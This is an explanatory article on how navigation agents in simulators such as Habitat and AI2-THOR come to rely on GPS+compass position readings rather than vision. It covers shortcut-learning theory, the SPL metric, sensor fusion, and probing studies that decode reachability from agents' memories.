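# Shortcut features in navigation agents that rely on position sensors instead of vision

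## Navigation agents, position sensors and shortcut features

A navigation agent is a program that steers a physical or simulated robot through a space, one move at a time, using sensor readings. Much of the research takes place in simulators, inside three-dimensional scans of real homes and offices, and many of the agents receive both camera images and a reading of their own position and heading. The position reading is just a few numbers, usually exact in simulation, and a network can learn from it easily. An agent may therefore come to depend on this reading where its designers expected it to use vision. Researchers who study what such an agent has stored about its surroundings may also mistakenly credit its vision with facts that came from the position reading.

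### Two navigation tasks

Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, sorted navigation tasks by the kind of goal. In point-goal navigation (PointNav), the agent must reach given coordinates in an unfamiliar building, such as a spot 5 m north and 3 m west of its start. In object-goal navigation (ObjectNav), it must find an object of a named category, such as a refrigerator, so it must draw on prior knowledge of what refrigerators look like and where people keep them. In both tasks, the agent must issue a stop action when it arrives. Anderson and colleagues insisted on this because an agent that only passes the goal by chance should earn no credit.

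ObjectNav needs further rules, since "reaching a chair" can mean several things. The agent may go to any chair in the building. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) recommended in *ObjectNav Revisited* that it stop within about 1 m of the object's surface, at a place where its body fits. The object should be visible from there, if necessary after the agent turns on the spot.

### The usual agent

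*Habitat* (Savva, Kadian et al., 2019) introduced a simulator that many later experiments use. Its agent is a cylinder 0.2 m across and 1.5 m tall with four actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn left 10°, turn right 10°, and stop. Several later benchmarks keep the forward step but use 30° turns. Motion is continuous, so an agent that walks into a wall may slide along it or stay where it is.

*DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent with a typical architecture, trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, a convolutional network called the image encoder compresses a 256 × 256 image into a vector. A separate small layer converts the goal, given as a distance and the cosine and sine of an angle, into 32 numbers. Another 32 numbers represent the previous action. A recurrent network, an LSTM, combines these inputs with its hidden state, the vector of activations that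 carries its memory from step to step (512 numbers per layer in the basic version). The output is a probability for each of the four actions and an estimate of future reward. The agent's policy is the whole mapping from inputs and memory to action probabilities.

During training the agent of Wijmans and colleagues received, at every step, the reward

$$r_t = -\Delta_t - 0.01,$$

where Δ is the change in geodesic distance to the goal, meaning the length of the shortest walkable path. A forward step of 0.25 m along that path thus earns 0.24, and a turn on the spot costs 0.01. A final bonus rewards an efficient arrival. The simulator computes the geodesic distance from the complete floor plan, which the agent never receives. An agent that heads straight for a goal behind a wall will find the straight-line distance shrinking while the reward may not improve at all.

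### What GPS+compass reports

GPS+compass is the usual name for a simulated sensor that gives an agent's position and heading relative to where the episode began. Despite its name, the sensor does not use satellites. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes it as an egomotion sensor that measures the changes in position and heading between successive steps, which add up to the agent's current pose.

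With the goal's coordinates in the same frame of reference, this reading is equivalent to a distance and direction to the goal. For a goal at **g**, a position **p** and a heading θ,

$$d_t = \lVert \mathbf{g} - \mathbf{p}_t \rVert, \qquad \varphi_t = \operatorname{angle}(\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{p}_t) - \theta_t .$$

Suppose the goal lies 4 m ahead of the start and 3 m to the left. At the start, the goal is 5 m away and about 37° to the agent's left. After the agent has walked 4 m straight ahead, the same subtraction puts the goal 3 m away and 90° to the left. These distances and angles don't account for walls, but the sequence of readings provides some indirect evidence of them. If the agent chose to move forward and its position changed by less than 0.25 m, something was in the way.

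Savva and colleagues found that earlier papers disagreed over whether PointNav gives the agent the goal coordinates once, at the start, or again at every step. Giving them once is more realistic, because a real robot has no oracle to keep updating them. The two versions would be equivalent in a simulator where every move comes out exactly as commanded and nothing obstructs it, because the agent could work out its position from its own actions. They defined the task as having a goal specified once, at the start, and made an ideal GPS+compass part of the agent's equipment, which let researchers vary the sensors without changing the task.

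Agents also rely on position sensors because nothing in the building marks the goal, and an agent without any estimate of its own position cannot tell when to stop. *Simple but Effective* (2021) kept the ideal sensor because baseline agents perform so badly without it that comparing them is not very informative.

The GPS+compass sensor matters less in ObjectNav. It can help an agent keep track of where it has been, but it cannot measure progress towards the object because the agent has no goal coordinates. Habitat's ObjectNav agents still have the sensor, whereas Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *ROBUSTNAV*, gave it to their PointNav agents but not to their ObjectNav agents. ObjectNav results may therefore come from agents with different sensors. Anderson and colleagues had already said that a paper must state when it assumes perfect odometry or GPS.

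### Success rate and SPL

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent stops at the goal; in Habitat's version of PointNav that means within 0.2 m of it. SPL, success weighted by path length, also takes account of the route. Each episode earns a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{S\,\ell}{\max(\ell,\,p)} ,$$

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest path and p the length of the path taken. SPL is the average of these scores over all episodes. Four invented episodes show the calculation.

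| Outcome | Shortest path | Path taken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at goal | 10 m | 10 m | 1.00 |
| Stopped at goal | 8 m | 10 m | 0.80 |
| Stopped at goal | 6 m | 12 m | 0.50 |
| Stopped just outside the radius | 9 m | 9.5 m | 0.00 |

The success rate is 75% and the SPL is 2.30 ÷ 4 = 0.575. In ObjectNav, ℓ is the distance to the nearest object of the right category, so an agent that walks past one chair to reach another succeeds but gets a low SPL.

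Batra and colleagues list several known defects of the measure. An agent that narrowly misses the goal scores the same as one that never moved, and an agent can turn on the spot to look around without lowering its score. Long paths also leave more room for error than short ones, which makes SPL a poor basis for comparing different sets of buildings. The two measures are still standard, though, and *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) still defines them this way.

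### The near-perfect result of 2019

In 2018 Anderson and colleagues expected an SPL of 0.5 to be a good level in reasonably complex buildings that the agent had never visited. The following year, Wijmans and colleagues used 64 graphics processors for 2.75 days to train an agent for 2.5 billion steps, or about 80 years at one step a second. With depth images and GPS+compass, the agent reached the goal in 99.6% of test episodes, in buildings absent from its training, with an SPL of 0.941. A larger network took slightly more efficient paths (SPL 0.948) but succeeded slightly less often (98.0%). Researchers came to regard PointNav as solved, at least when images are noiseless, the agent moves exactly as commanded, and localisation is perfect (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation*).

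The score does not show how much vision contributed. Savva and colleagues had already found, after a much shorter training run, that agents with colour images barely outperformed agents with no images (an SPL of 0.46 against 0.42 on one set of buildings). They suspected this was because both had GPS. In the longer runs of Wijmans and colleagues, an agent with GPS+compass and no camera still reached the goal in 97.3% of validation episodes, though by considerably longer paths. An agent with colour images and no GPS+compass had an SPL of only 0.15.

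Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) note in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation* that the method that nearly solved PointNav achieved only about 6% success on ObjectNav. The missing direction to the goal may explain part of the gap, but it cannot explain all of it, because ObjectNav also requires search and object recognition.

Later designs differ in how they handle position sensing. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), the organisers of the annual Habitat challenge removed GPS+compass from PointNav in 2020 to make the task more realistic. *OctoNav* (2025), which describes a single model for several navigation tasks, follows the same rule. The instruction contains the starting coordinates, starting orientation and target coordinates, and the model receives no position updates on the way.

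*ABot-N1* (2026) presents a model that takes colour images from one or more cameras, a goal in words and, optionally, a signal from odometry or other proprioception (a robot's sensing of its own state). The model uses no depth images or global metric map. For point goals, the words give an offset in metres from the robot, and a localisation error can shift the target into a traffic lane or a flower bed. *GG-Nav* (2026) covers ObjectNav and two related benchmarks. Its simulated robot has colour and depth cameras, and the task configuration also enables GPS and compass. A model's decisions may depend heavily on an available sensor or hardly at all.

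### When a position reading is a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, classify the rules that a network can learn by where those rules work. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new ones from the same distribution. A shortcut also works on those new examples, which make up the standard test, but fails under changed conditions where the intended solution would still work. A shortcut feature is the input that such a rule relies on. It predicts success in training but stops doing so under conditions that the agent is meant to handle.

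In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters break the link between shape and location, its accuracy falls to chance, because it had learned the locations.

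The standard PointNav test has a similar limitation. The test buildings are new, which rules out memorised floor plans, but the position sensor is as perfect as it was in training. A policy that relies heavily on the sensor may therefore score the same as one that could manage with a poor sensor.

Reliance on the position sensor is not necessarily a fault. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and PointNav's designers supplied the sensor on purpose, so an agent that uses it to find the direction of the goal is doing what they asked. The same dependence would be sensible for a warehouse robot with accurate positioning beacons. It becomes a shortcut when the agent is meant to work in a home where wheels slip and position estimates drift, and where the cameras ought to correct the error. Whether reliance on an input is a shortcut depends on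 the training conditions and the intended use, so nobody can tell by inspecting the network alone.

An agent's reliance on a cue can mislead an observer even when that reliance is legitimate. Geirhos and colleagues recount, from a personal communication, a case in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The researchers had thought the rats were using subtle differences in the walls' colour, though rats have poor colour vision. The rats had still solved the maze, so the only mistake was the researchers' conclusion about their eyesight. Geirhos and colleagues conclude from cases like this that nobody should attribute to a high-level ability what shortcut learning can adequately explain.

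### Presence, decodability and use

For navigation agents, that caution means distinguishing three easily confused claims. Suppose a wall is just to the agent's left.

The claim of presence is that the inputs contain this information. A depth image taken while the agent faced the wall contains it. The position readings may also contain it, if the agent tried to walk that way earlier and failed to advance. Presence depends on sensors and geometry, so one can often establish it without examining a network.

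Researchers test whether a fact about the world is decodable from an agent's hidden state by training a probe, a separate small model, to predict that fact from the agent's activations. In several experiments the fact is reachability, meaning whether the agent could stand at a given nearby location. If the probe succeeds, the agent's memory contains the information in a form the probe can extract. This does not identify which input supplied the information, because images and position readings may carry overlapping evidence about the same wall. It also does not show that training put the information there, because a recurrent network with random weights also retains traces of its recent inputs. If the probe fails, the information may still be present, because the probe may have been too weak to extract it.

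A policy uses information if it acts on it, so that the agent would have moved differently had the information been different. A successful probe cannot establish use, because memory can hold a great deal of information that has no effect on the next action. Establishing use requires an intervention, such as a sensor ablation, in which the experimenter replaces one input with zeros, noise or shuffled values and observes what the agent does. In PointNav, ablating the position sensor is hard to interpret because its reading also supplies the direction of the goal. An agent that fails without it may have lost information about nearby walls, or may have lost only the goal direction.

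## Why training can favour position readings over images

A PointNav agent gets the same reward for moving closer to its goal whichever sensor guided it. Training therefore strengthens whichever connections in the network produce progress soonest. There are good reasons to expect many of these connections to start at the position sensor, although most of the supporting theory concerns simpler networks than those used in navigation agents.

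### The position reading and the reward

Position readings contain far fewer numbers than images. The blind agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* received three coordinates and a heading, plus three numbers for the goal. A 256 × 256 depth image has 65,536 values, and a colour image of that size has 196,608. The coordinates also mean the same thing in every building, whereas a dark rectangle in an image may be a doorway, a wardrobe or a television. The agent's image encoder starts with random weights, so it must learn to turn pixels into surfaces and distances before the agent can use the image.

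Agents still have to learn to use the coordinates. The blind agents did not learn to stop reliably from coordinates alone, so the researchers added an input giving the distance to the goal, capped at 0.5 m.

The position reading also has a close connection to the reward. In this work, the agent earned the progress term described earlier, less 0.001 per step, and a bonus of 2.5 for success. Over a whole episode, the progress terms cancel except for the first and last distances:

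$$\sum_t r_t = d_0 - d_T - 0.001\,T + 2.5\,S ,$$

where d₀ and d_T are the geodesic distances to the goal at the start and end, T is the number of steps before the agent stops, and S has the same meaning as in SPL. Suppose the goal is 10 m away. An agent on the shortest path needs 40 forward steps, and one that walks 16 m needs 64. If we ignore turns, their totals are 12.46 and 12.44. An agent that wanders about and ends up no closer to the goal earns slightly less than zero.

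Training also discounts later rewards, here by 1% per step, which makes the faster route more valuable. If both agents progress evenly, the discounted totals are about 9.9 for the faster agent and 8.7 for the slower one. Most of the reward comes from reaching the goal at all, which requires knowing where the goal is. A smaller part comes from avoiding detours, and a camera helps most with that.

### Predictive features and available features

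In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They built artificial datasets with two hidden features. The core feature matched the correct label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature matched it no more often than that. They mixed both into a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal.

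When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues measured this bias against a statistically optimal classifier, which would also make some use of both features. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong and right 85% of the time, the bias grew with the number of layers. The researchers also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the bias occurs in networks with ReLUs, a common nonlinear unit, but not in two-layer linear networks.

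The comparison with navigation is imperfect, because size affects how available a feature is, and a camera image is much larger than a handful of coordinates. In another experiment, an image classifier relied on the larger of two coloured shapes, even when the colour of the smaller one was more predictive. But availability also depends on what Hermann and colleagues call nesting, the number of nonlinear transformations between a feature and the raw input. The agent's coordinates are directly in the input, while the network must compute the distance to a wall from pixels. The usual agent also has a separate layer for the goal reading, so the much larger image input does not overwhelm it.

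Shah and colleagues (2020) found a more extreme preference, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examines. Each training image paired a handwritten digit with a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the photograph made no difference, and neither larger networks nor several standard remedies changed this. The 2026 paper nevertheless reports that networks learn from the photographs, which can be seen by keeping only the strongest components of what they have learned.

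Networks also favour some cues over others that work equally well. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that they tend to rely on colour rather than orientation, and attributes this to the larger number of weight settings that implement the simpler rule.

These findings do not all support a single preference for simplicity. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that some concern the order in which networks learn smooth and rapidly varying functions, while others concern simple and complex statistics of the data. Training may even favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, rather than simple ones. That would also explain a preference for the position reading, which appears in the same form at every step.

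### How one input can hold back another

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) explain mathematically why some features come first. Their simplest case is a two-layer linear network with very small starting weights. Early in training, the weights for each pattern in the input grow exponentially, at a rate s that depends on how strongly the pattern correlates with the desired output. If the weights start at size ε, then by the time those for the strongest pattern reach a size of about 1, those for the next pattern have reached only about

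$$\varepsilon^{\,1 - s_2/s_1} .$$

With ε = 0.001 and a second pattern half as strong as the first, this is about 0.03, so the network has learned the first pattern and almost nothing of the second. Its error then barely changes until it learns the second pattern. These plateaus occur near saddle points, where the gradient is almost zero even though better solutions exist.

The second pattern may never catch up if it is redundant. For an input z, a desired output y and a current linear map W, the weights change in proportion to

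$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - Wz)\,z^{\mathsf T}\big],$$

the average product of the remaining error and the input. Once the position reading has removed all the error that a visual feature could have removed, this product is zero for the visual feature, and its weights stop growing.

*Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds that the later the layer at which a network combines two inputs, the longer it relies on only one of them. Navigation agents usually combine position readings with images only after the image encoder.

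A network may not learn the most useful input first. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) proposed that joint training favours whichever input is fastest to learn from. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which the model learned one of two sensors first, although the other reduced the error more. According to *Modality Competition* (2022), inputs can compete so strongly during training that a network with only the best input outperforms one that is trained on all of them and combines them late.

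A network that neglects an input may still be able to learn from it. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes image classifiers that rely on a few low-frequency components, which are broad patterns of light and dark. The gradients from these components suppress those from fine detail, but networks can learn the fine detail when the easier components no longer interfere.

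Most of this theory concerns supervised learning, where every example comes with a correct answer. A navigation agent learns from rewards, has a memory, and changes its own training data whenever it changes its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier reports of simple-first learning in reinforcement learning, but their equations do not describe an agent like that of Wijmans and colleagues. The equations make it plausible that such an agent would prefer position, but they do not predict how strong that preference would be.

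### Whether more training would help

More data can move a network away from a shortcut, but only if the shortcut makes mistakes. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. The description has two parts, the model itself and the corrections needed where it predicts badly:

$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

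where L is the length of the model in bits, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example that its errors require. A simple model has a small L. A complex model with better predictions becomes worthwhile once there are enough examples to repay its greater length:

$$N^{*} = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}} .$$

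Suppose that estimating position from images takes 50,000 more bits than reading the sensor. If sensor errors add 0.1 bits per example, vision becomes worthwhile after 500,000 examples. If they add 0.001 bits, it becomes worthwhile after 50 million. If the sensor is perfect, vision cannot save any bits per example, so no amount of data makes the switch worthwhile.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to sort into small and large numbers. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes and shuffled one feature at a time to see which the networks relied on. The dataset sizes at which reliance switched from one feature to another correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes, although the networks switched more gradually than the idealised learner, which changed all at once. When the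 colour was less reliable, the switch happened at a smaller dataset size, which suggests that noise in a position sensor would encourage an agent to learn visual localisation sooner. A pretrained image encoder should also help, because it already contains some of the structure that the agent would otherwise have to learn.

More data was not always better in these experiments. The images also carried watermarks, which were highly predictive but took many examples to memorise. With moderate amounts of data the networks relied on the digit's shape, but with more they switched to the watermarks, which would no longer be predictive in a new environment.

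*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) suggests another way a network can move beyond a shortcut. Once the network has fully learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it produce little further gradient, so the few that contradict it have relatively more influence. In a capable network, this can be enough to overcome its initial preference. In PointNav with a perfect sensor, the reported position is never wrong, but in many examples the direct line to the goal runs into a wall, and these can teach an agent to look for obstacles.

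### A worked example of sensor fusion

The effect of a perfect training sensor is easiest to see in a simple formula for combining two position estimates:

$$\hat{x} = w\,x_{\text{sensor}} + (1-w)\,x_{\text{vision}}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_p^2} .$$

Here σᵥ and σₚ are the typical errors (standard deviations) of the visual estimate and the sensor reading. This choice of w gives the smallest expected squared error if the two errors are independent and average zero. With a visual error of 0.20 m and a sensor error of 0.01 m, w is 0.9975, so vision contributes 0.25%.

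At that weight, more accurate vision barely helps. Halving the visual error to 0.10 m would improve the best combined estimate by less than 0.05 mm, so training under these conditions would give an agent practically no incentive to improve its visual localisation.

The table compares the old weight with the best new one when the sensor's error rises to 0.50 m, as it might on a robot with slipping wheels. The values in the last column hold if the errors are normally distributed, independent and equally large in both horizontal directions, and the agent stops exactly where it estimates the goal to be.

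| Situation | Weight on sensor | Combined error | Stops within 0.2 m of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor error 0.01 m | 0.9975 | 0.01 m | almost always |
| Sensor error 0.50 m, old weight | 0.9975 | 0.50 m | about 8% |
| Sensor error 0.50 m, new weight | 0.14 | 0.19 m | about 44% |

With the old weight, the error is two and a half times the success radius of 0.2 m. Re-weighting reduces the error to just under the radius, slightly less than with vision alone, although the agent would still miss more than half the time. The visual estimate was equally good in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the change in how much weight the agent gave it.

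A neural network has no single number w, and its response to each input can vary with the situation. But to learn when to rely less on the sensor, it needs training episodes in which the sensor's quality varies, and some sign of when the sensor is wrong. A mismatch between the reported motion and the motion visible in the images could provide that sign, but training with a perfect sensor never produces such a mismatch. The formula also assumes that errors average out, while a drifting sensor can be wrong in the same direction for a long time.

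### Causal confusion and copied actions

Some agents learn by imitation, by learning to predict an expert's next action from recorded observations. Extra inputs can make such an agent worse. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network given images of the road and the dashboard can predict braking from the light without learning to detect pedestrians. When the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may not brake at all. A network given only images of the road has to predict braking from the road itself, and can drive better as a result.

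In causal confusion, a network trained to imitate an expert treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested this by adding the previous action to the observations in simulated control tasks and video games, and the imitators did worse. The paper's remedy was to train a policy that could work with different subsets of the inputs, then use trial runs or questions to the expert to find the right subset.

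A network can also copy past actions without receiving them as input. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied imitators that can infer the expert's last action from several recent observations. If an expert walks 5 m down a corridor in 20 forward steps, repeating the previous action correctly predicts 19 of them. The rule fails when the expert turns, which is rare in the data but essential for navigation.

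Readings of the agent's own motion can cause the same problem. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that driving networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, because a car waiting at a red light usually stays still from one moment to the next. Some of these networks stopped and then had difficulty restarting. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, summarise research indicating that robot-arm policies may also favour concise proprioceptive signals over vision.

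Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because the agent experiences the results of its own actions. If it kept repeating its last action, it would soon get stuck against a wall and earn no reward. But the agent cannot learn by trial and error that trusting a sensor is dangerous if that sensor is never wrong during training.

### A wrong input or a wrong goal

Dependence on an unreliable input differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it and continued skilfully to the end. A PointNav agent with a drifting sensor still heads for the right coordinates but is wrong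 about where it is, so an accurate reading would put it back on course. If every training goal happened to be near a doorway and the agent had learned to head for doorways instead, an accurate reading would not help.

### Obstacles still have to be sensed

The ease of learning from position readings does not prove that a PointNav agent ignores its camera, because a camera can help it find a shorter path. An agent with only position readings detects a wall only after bumping into it, and must then try one way round and perhaps turn back. An agent with a camera can see the gap from across the room. The blind agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* had an SPL of 62.9%, compared with 83.0% for a depth-camera agent that other researchers had trained on a larger set of buildings.

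In Marty and colleagues' terms, seeing obstacles reduces errors that the position sensor cannot remove, so with enough training it should become worth learning, even if the agent learns it late. Visual localisation does not reduce such errors while the sensor is perfect. This suggests that an agent will use position to find the goal and decide when to stop, and vision to get round furniture and walls. The theory does not predict how completely a given agent will separate these uses.

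## Decoding reachability from an agent's memory

If a PointNav agent uses its position reading to find the goal and its camera to avoid furniture, its memory of nearby obstacles should come from the camera. *What Do Navigation Agents Learn About Their Environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) looked for this kind of memory in trained agents. The researchers could decode reachability from the PointNav agents in every direction, including behind the agent, but they could also decode it from networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about images. The information most likely came from the position reading, and the geometry below shows how that is possible.

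### The agents and the probes

Dwivedi and colleagues named their method iSEE, short for Interpretability System for Embodied Agents. They applied it to PointNav and ObjectNav agents in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished household rooms. Each agent's image encoder was either a ResNet (a standard deep convolutional network) or a simpler convolutional network. A recurrent network with a hidden state of 512 units then received the encoder's output and the goal.

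At every step, the goal input to a PointNav agent was the current distance and direction to its goal, the equivalent of GPS+compass. The goal input to an ObjectNav agent was only the object's category, which doesn't change during an episode and so contains no information about motion.

To collect data for the probes, people steered the agents through the rooms, producing 59 trajectories for training and 42 for validation. At each step, the network processed what the agent would have sensed there, and the researchers recorded its hidden state. Because every network received observations from the same routes, the probes could not perform better on a trained agent than on an untrained one merely because the trained agent had visited places that were easier to decode.

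For reachability, the researchers sampled 36 places around the agent, on three rings and in 12 directions spaced 30° apart. Each place was either free or blocked. The rings turn with the agent, so 0° is always straight ahead. A camera with a 90° field of view would cover only the directions at 0° and 30° to either side, or 9 of the 36 places, and furniture might hide some of those. Information about the other 27 has to come from earlier images, position readings, or regularities in how rooms are laid out.

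The probes were gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree makes a prediction by checking a series of thresholds, such as whether the activation of unit 17 is above 0.3. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. These probes can find nonlinear combinations of units that a linear probe would miss. Their failure is therefore stronger evidence that the information is missing from the agent's memory, but their success is weaker evidence that the agent can use it, because the agent's own output layer may be unable to extract what the trees extract.

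Dwivedi and colleagues also probed for other facts, including whether the target was visible and how far the agent had come from its starting point. As controls, they used the same networks with random, untrained weights. The code repository, Allen AI's *iSEE*, includes a script that runs this comparison for the ObjectNav agent with the ResNet encoder.

### What the probes found

In ObjectNav, the probes did best for places straight ahead of the agent, with a correlation of 0.45 between predicted and actual reachability and an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. This AUC means that the probe scored a randomly chosen free place above a randomly chosen blocked one three times out of four, compared with half the time for guessing. The predictions are useful but far from an accurate floor plan, since a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variance.

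The results were weaker for places behind the ObjectNav agent, as expected if most of the information came from the current image and the agent retained little of what it had seen earlier. If the agent had built a lasting map of the room from its images, the results should also have been good for places that had recently left its view.

In PointNav, the probes could predict reachability at all angles, including behind the agent, where it has no camera. Reachability could also be decoded from the untrained controls, so this result is weak evidence that the trained agent had looked around and remembered a map of its surroundings. A network with random weights has had no opportunity to learn what a wall looks like or that walls are worth remembering, so whatever the probe found there was already easy to extract from the inputs.

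The trained PointNav agent may still have encoded some visual information about obstacles. If that information duplicated what its position readings supplied, the probe's score might barely rise.

### Replacing one input at a time

To find out where the information came from, Dwivedi and colleagues ablated two sensor inputs separately on PointNav. When they replaced only the position input with noise, the probes predicted places in view better. When they set only the images to zero, the probes predicted places behind the agent better.

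The two patterns are consistent with what each sensor detects. A camera gives evidence about what is in front of the agent, while a position sensor gives evidence about where the agent has just been, which is usually behind it if it walks forwards. An agent with both inputs has evidence about more directions than an agent with only one, which would explain why PointNav agents had no weak side.

This could also explain the difference between the two tasks. The ObjectNav agent had no goal reading that changed as it moved, so it lacked the input that best reveals free space behind an agent, and its probes were weakest in that region. The difference does not necessarily mean that PointNav teaches an agent more about its surroundings than ObjectNav does.

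### How goal readings reveal free space

If the goal is straight ahead and an agent's readings of the distance to it are 3.00 m, 2.75 m and 2.50 m, with no change of direction, the agent has moved forward 0.25 m twice. The spot 0.5 m behind it must be free, because the agent stood there two steps ago. This inference requires no image and is certain as long as the sensor is accurate and nothing has since moved into that spot.

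If the agent then turns 30° to the right, the free spot that was directly behind it is now 150° to its right. The probed places are also 30° apart, so each such turn moves the spot by exactly one place on the ring, and after six such turns the agent is facing it. A record of recent readings can therefore provide information about any direction, depending on how the agent has turned since it walked there.

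Usually the goal is off to one side, and a forward step changes the distance by less than the length of the step. If the goal is at distance d and at an angle θ from the agent's heading, then after a forward step of length s the new distance d′ follows from the law of cosines:

$$d'^2 = d^2 + s^2 - 2ds\cos\theta .$$

The angle to the goal also changes, unless the goal is directly ahead or behind. For a goal 3.00 m away and a step of 0.25 m, the readings would be as follows.

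| Direction of goal before the step | Distance after the step | Direction after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (straight ahead) | 2.75 m | 0° |
| 60° | 2.88 m | 64.3° |
| 87.6° | 3.00 m | 92.4° |
| 90° | 3.01 m | 94.8° |
| 180° (directly behind) | 3.25 m | 180° |
| Any direction, but the step is blocked | 3.00 m | unchanged |

An unchanged distance after a forward step suggests a collision but does not prove one. As the third row shows, when the goal is almost exactly to one side, a successful step can leave the distance the same and change only the direction. If neither number has changed, the agent has not moved. An agent that can only step forward and turn can work this out without a record of its last action. A successful step changes at least one of the two numbers and a turn changes the direction, so two identical readings in a row mean that something blocked a step.

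More generally, when the agent has not turned between two readings, the distance it actually moved is

$$s = \sqrt{d^2 + d'^2 - 2dd'\cos(\varphi' - \varphi)} ,$$

where φ and φ′ are the directions to the goal before and after. A result of 0.25 m means a clear step, and zero means a collision. In simulators that let an agent slide along a wall, the result may lie in between.

Adding up these movements gives the path the agent has walked. Every place on the path is free, and each collision marks a blocked place just ahead of where it happened. If an agent bumps into a cupboard and then turns 90° to the right, its earlier readings are enough to establish that the cupboard is now on its left.

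Position readings provide no direct evidence about places the agent has neither stood in nor tried to enter, but they may still help a probe guess whether those places are free. Free floor tends to be continuous, so a spot beside a long, unobstructed path is more likely to be free than one beside a place where the agent has just collided three times. A probe trained on dozens of trajectories could learn such regularities without any information about the room's appearance. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) decoded maps from the memories of agents that had no camera.

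### Why random weights can be enough

These calculations need at least two readings from different times, while the probe sees only the hidden state at a single moment. An untrained network can serve as a record of recent inputs because of how a recurrent network updates its state. In the simplest kind, the update is

$$h_t = \tanh(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t) ,$$

where x is the input, h is the hidden state, and W and U are tables of weights. When the activations are small, tanh leaves them almost unchanged, so the state is approximately a sum over past inputs:

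$$h_t \approx Ux_t + WUx_{t-1} + W^2Ux_{t-2} + \dots$$

Each past reading remains in the sum, after passing through W once for every step since it arrived. If W shrinks a typical vector to 80% of its length, a reading keeps 64% of its original strength after two steps, 11% after ten, and about 0.1% after thirty. Random weights also map readings from different times to different directions in the 512-dimensional state. Ten steps of distances and directions are only 20 numbers, or 30 if the network receives each direction as a sine and cosine, so the state has more than enough dimensions to keep them apart.

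An example with two units shows how movement can become readable without any training. Suppose both units receive only the distance to the goal. At each step, unit A averages its old value equally with the new reading, while unit B gives 80% of the weight to its old value and 20% to the new reading. After a long wait at 3.00 m, both units stand at 3.00. If the readings then fall to 2.75 and 2.50, unit A drops to about 2.69 and unit B to 2.86, a difference of about 0.17. If a wall had stopped the agent, both units would still be at 3.00 and the difference would be zero.

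The two units retain past readings for different lengths of time, which is enough for a probe to distinguish recent movement from standing still, even though neither unit meaningfully represents free space. In a network of 512 randomly connected units, many pairs will differ in this way, and some single units will respond to changes in the readings by chance. A boosted-tree probe can select the most useful of them. Engineers use the same property deliberately in reservoir computing, where they leave a recurrent network's random weights fixed and train only a readout.

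The network also retains traces of past images, but it has not learned to turn pixels into surfaces and distances. It may do some of this by accident, but much less readily than it can detect a drop in a sensor reading.

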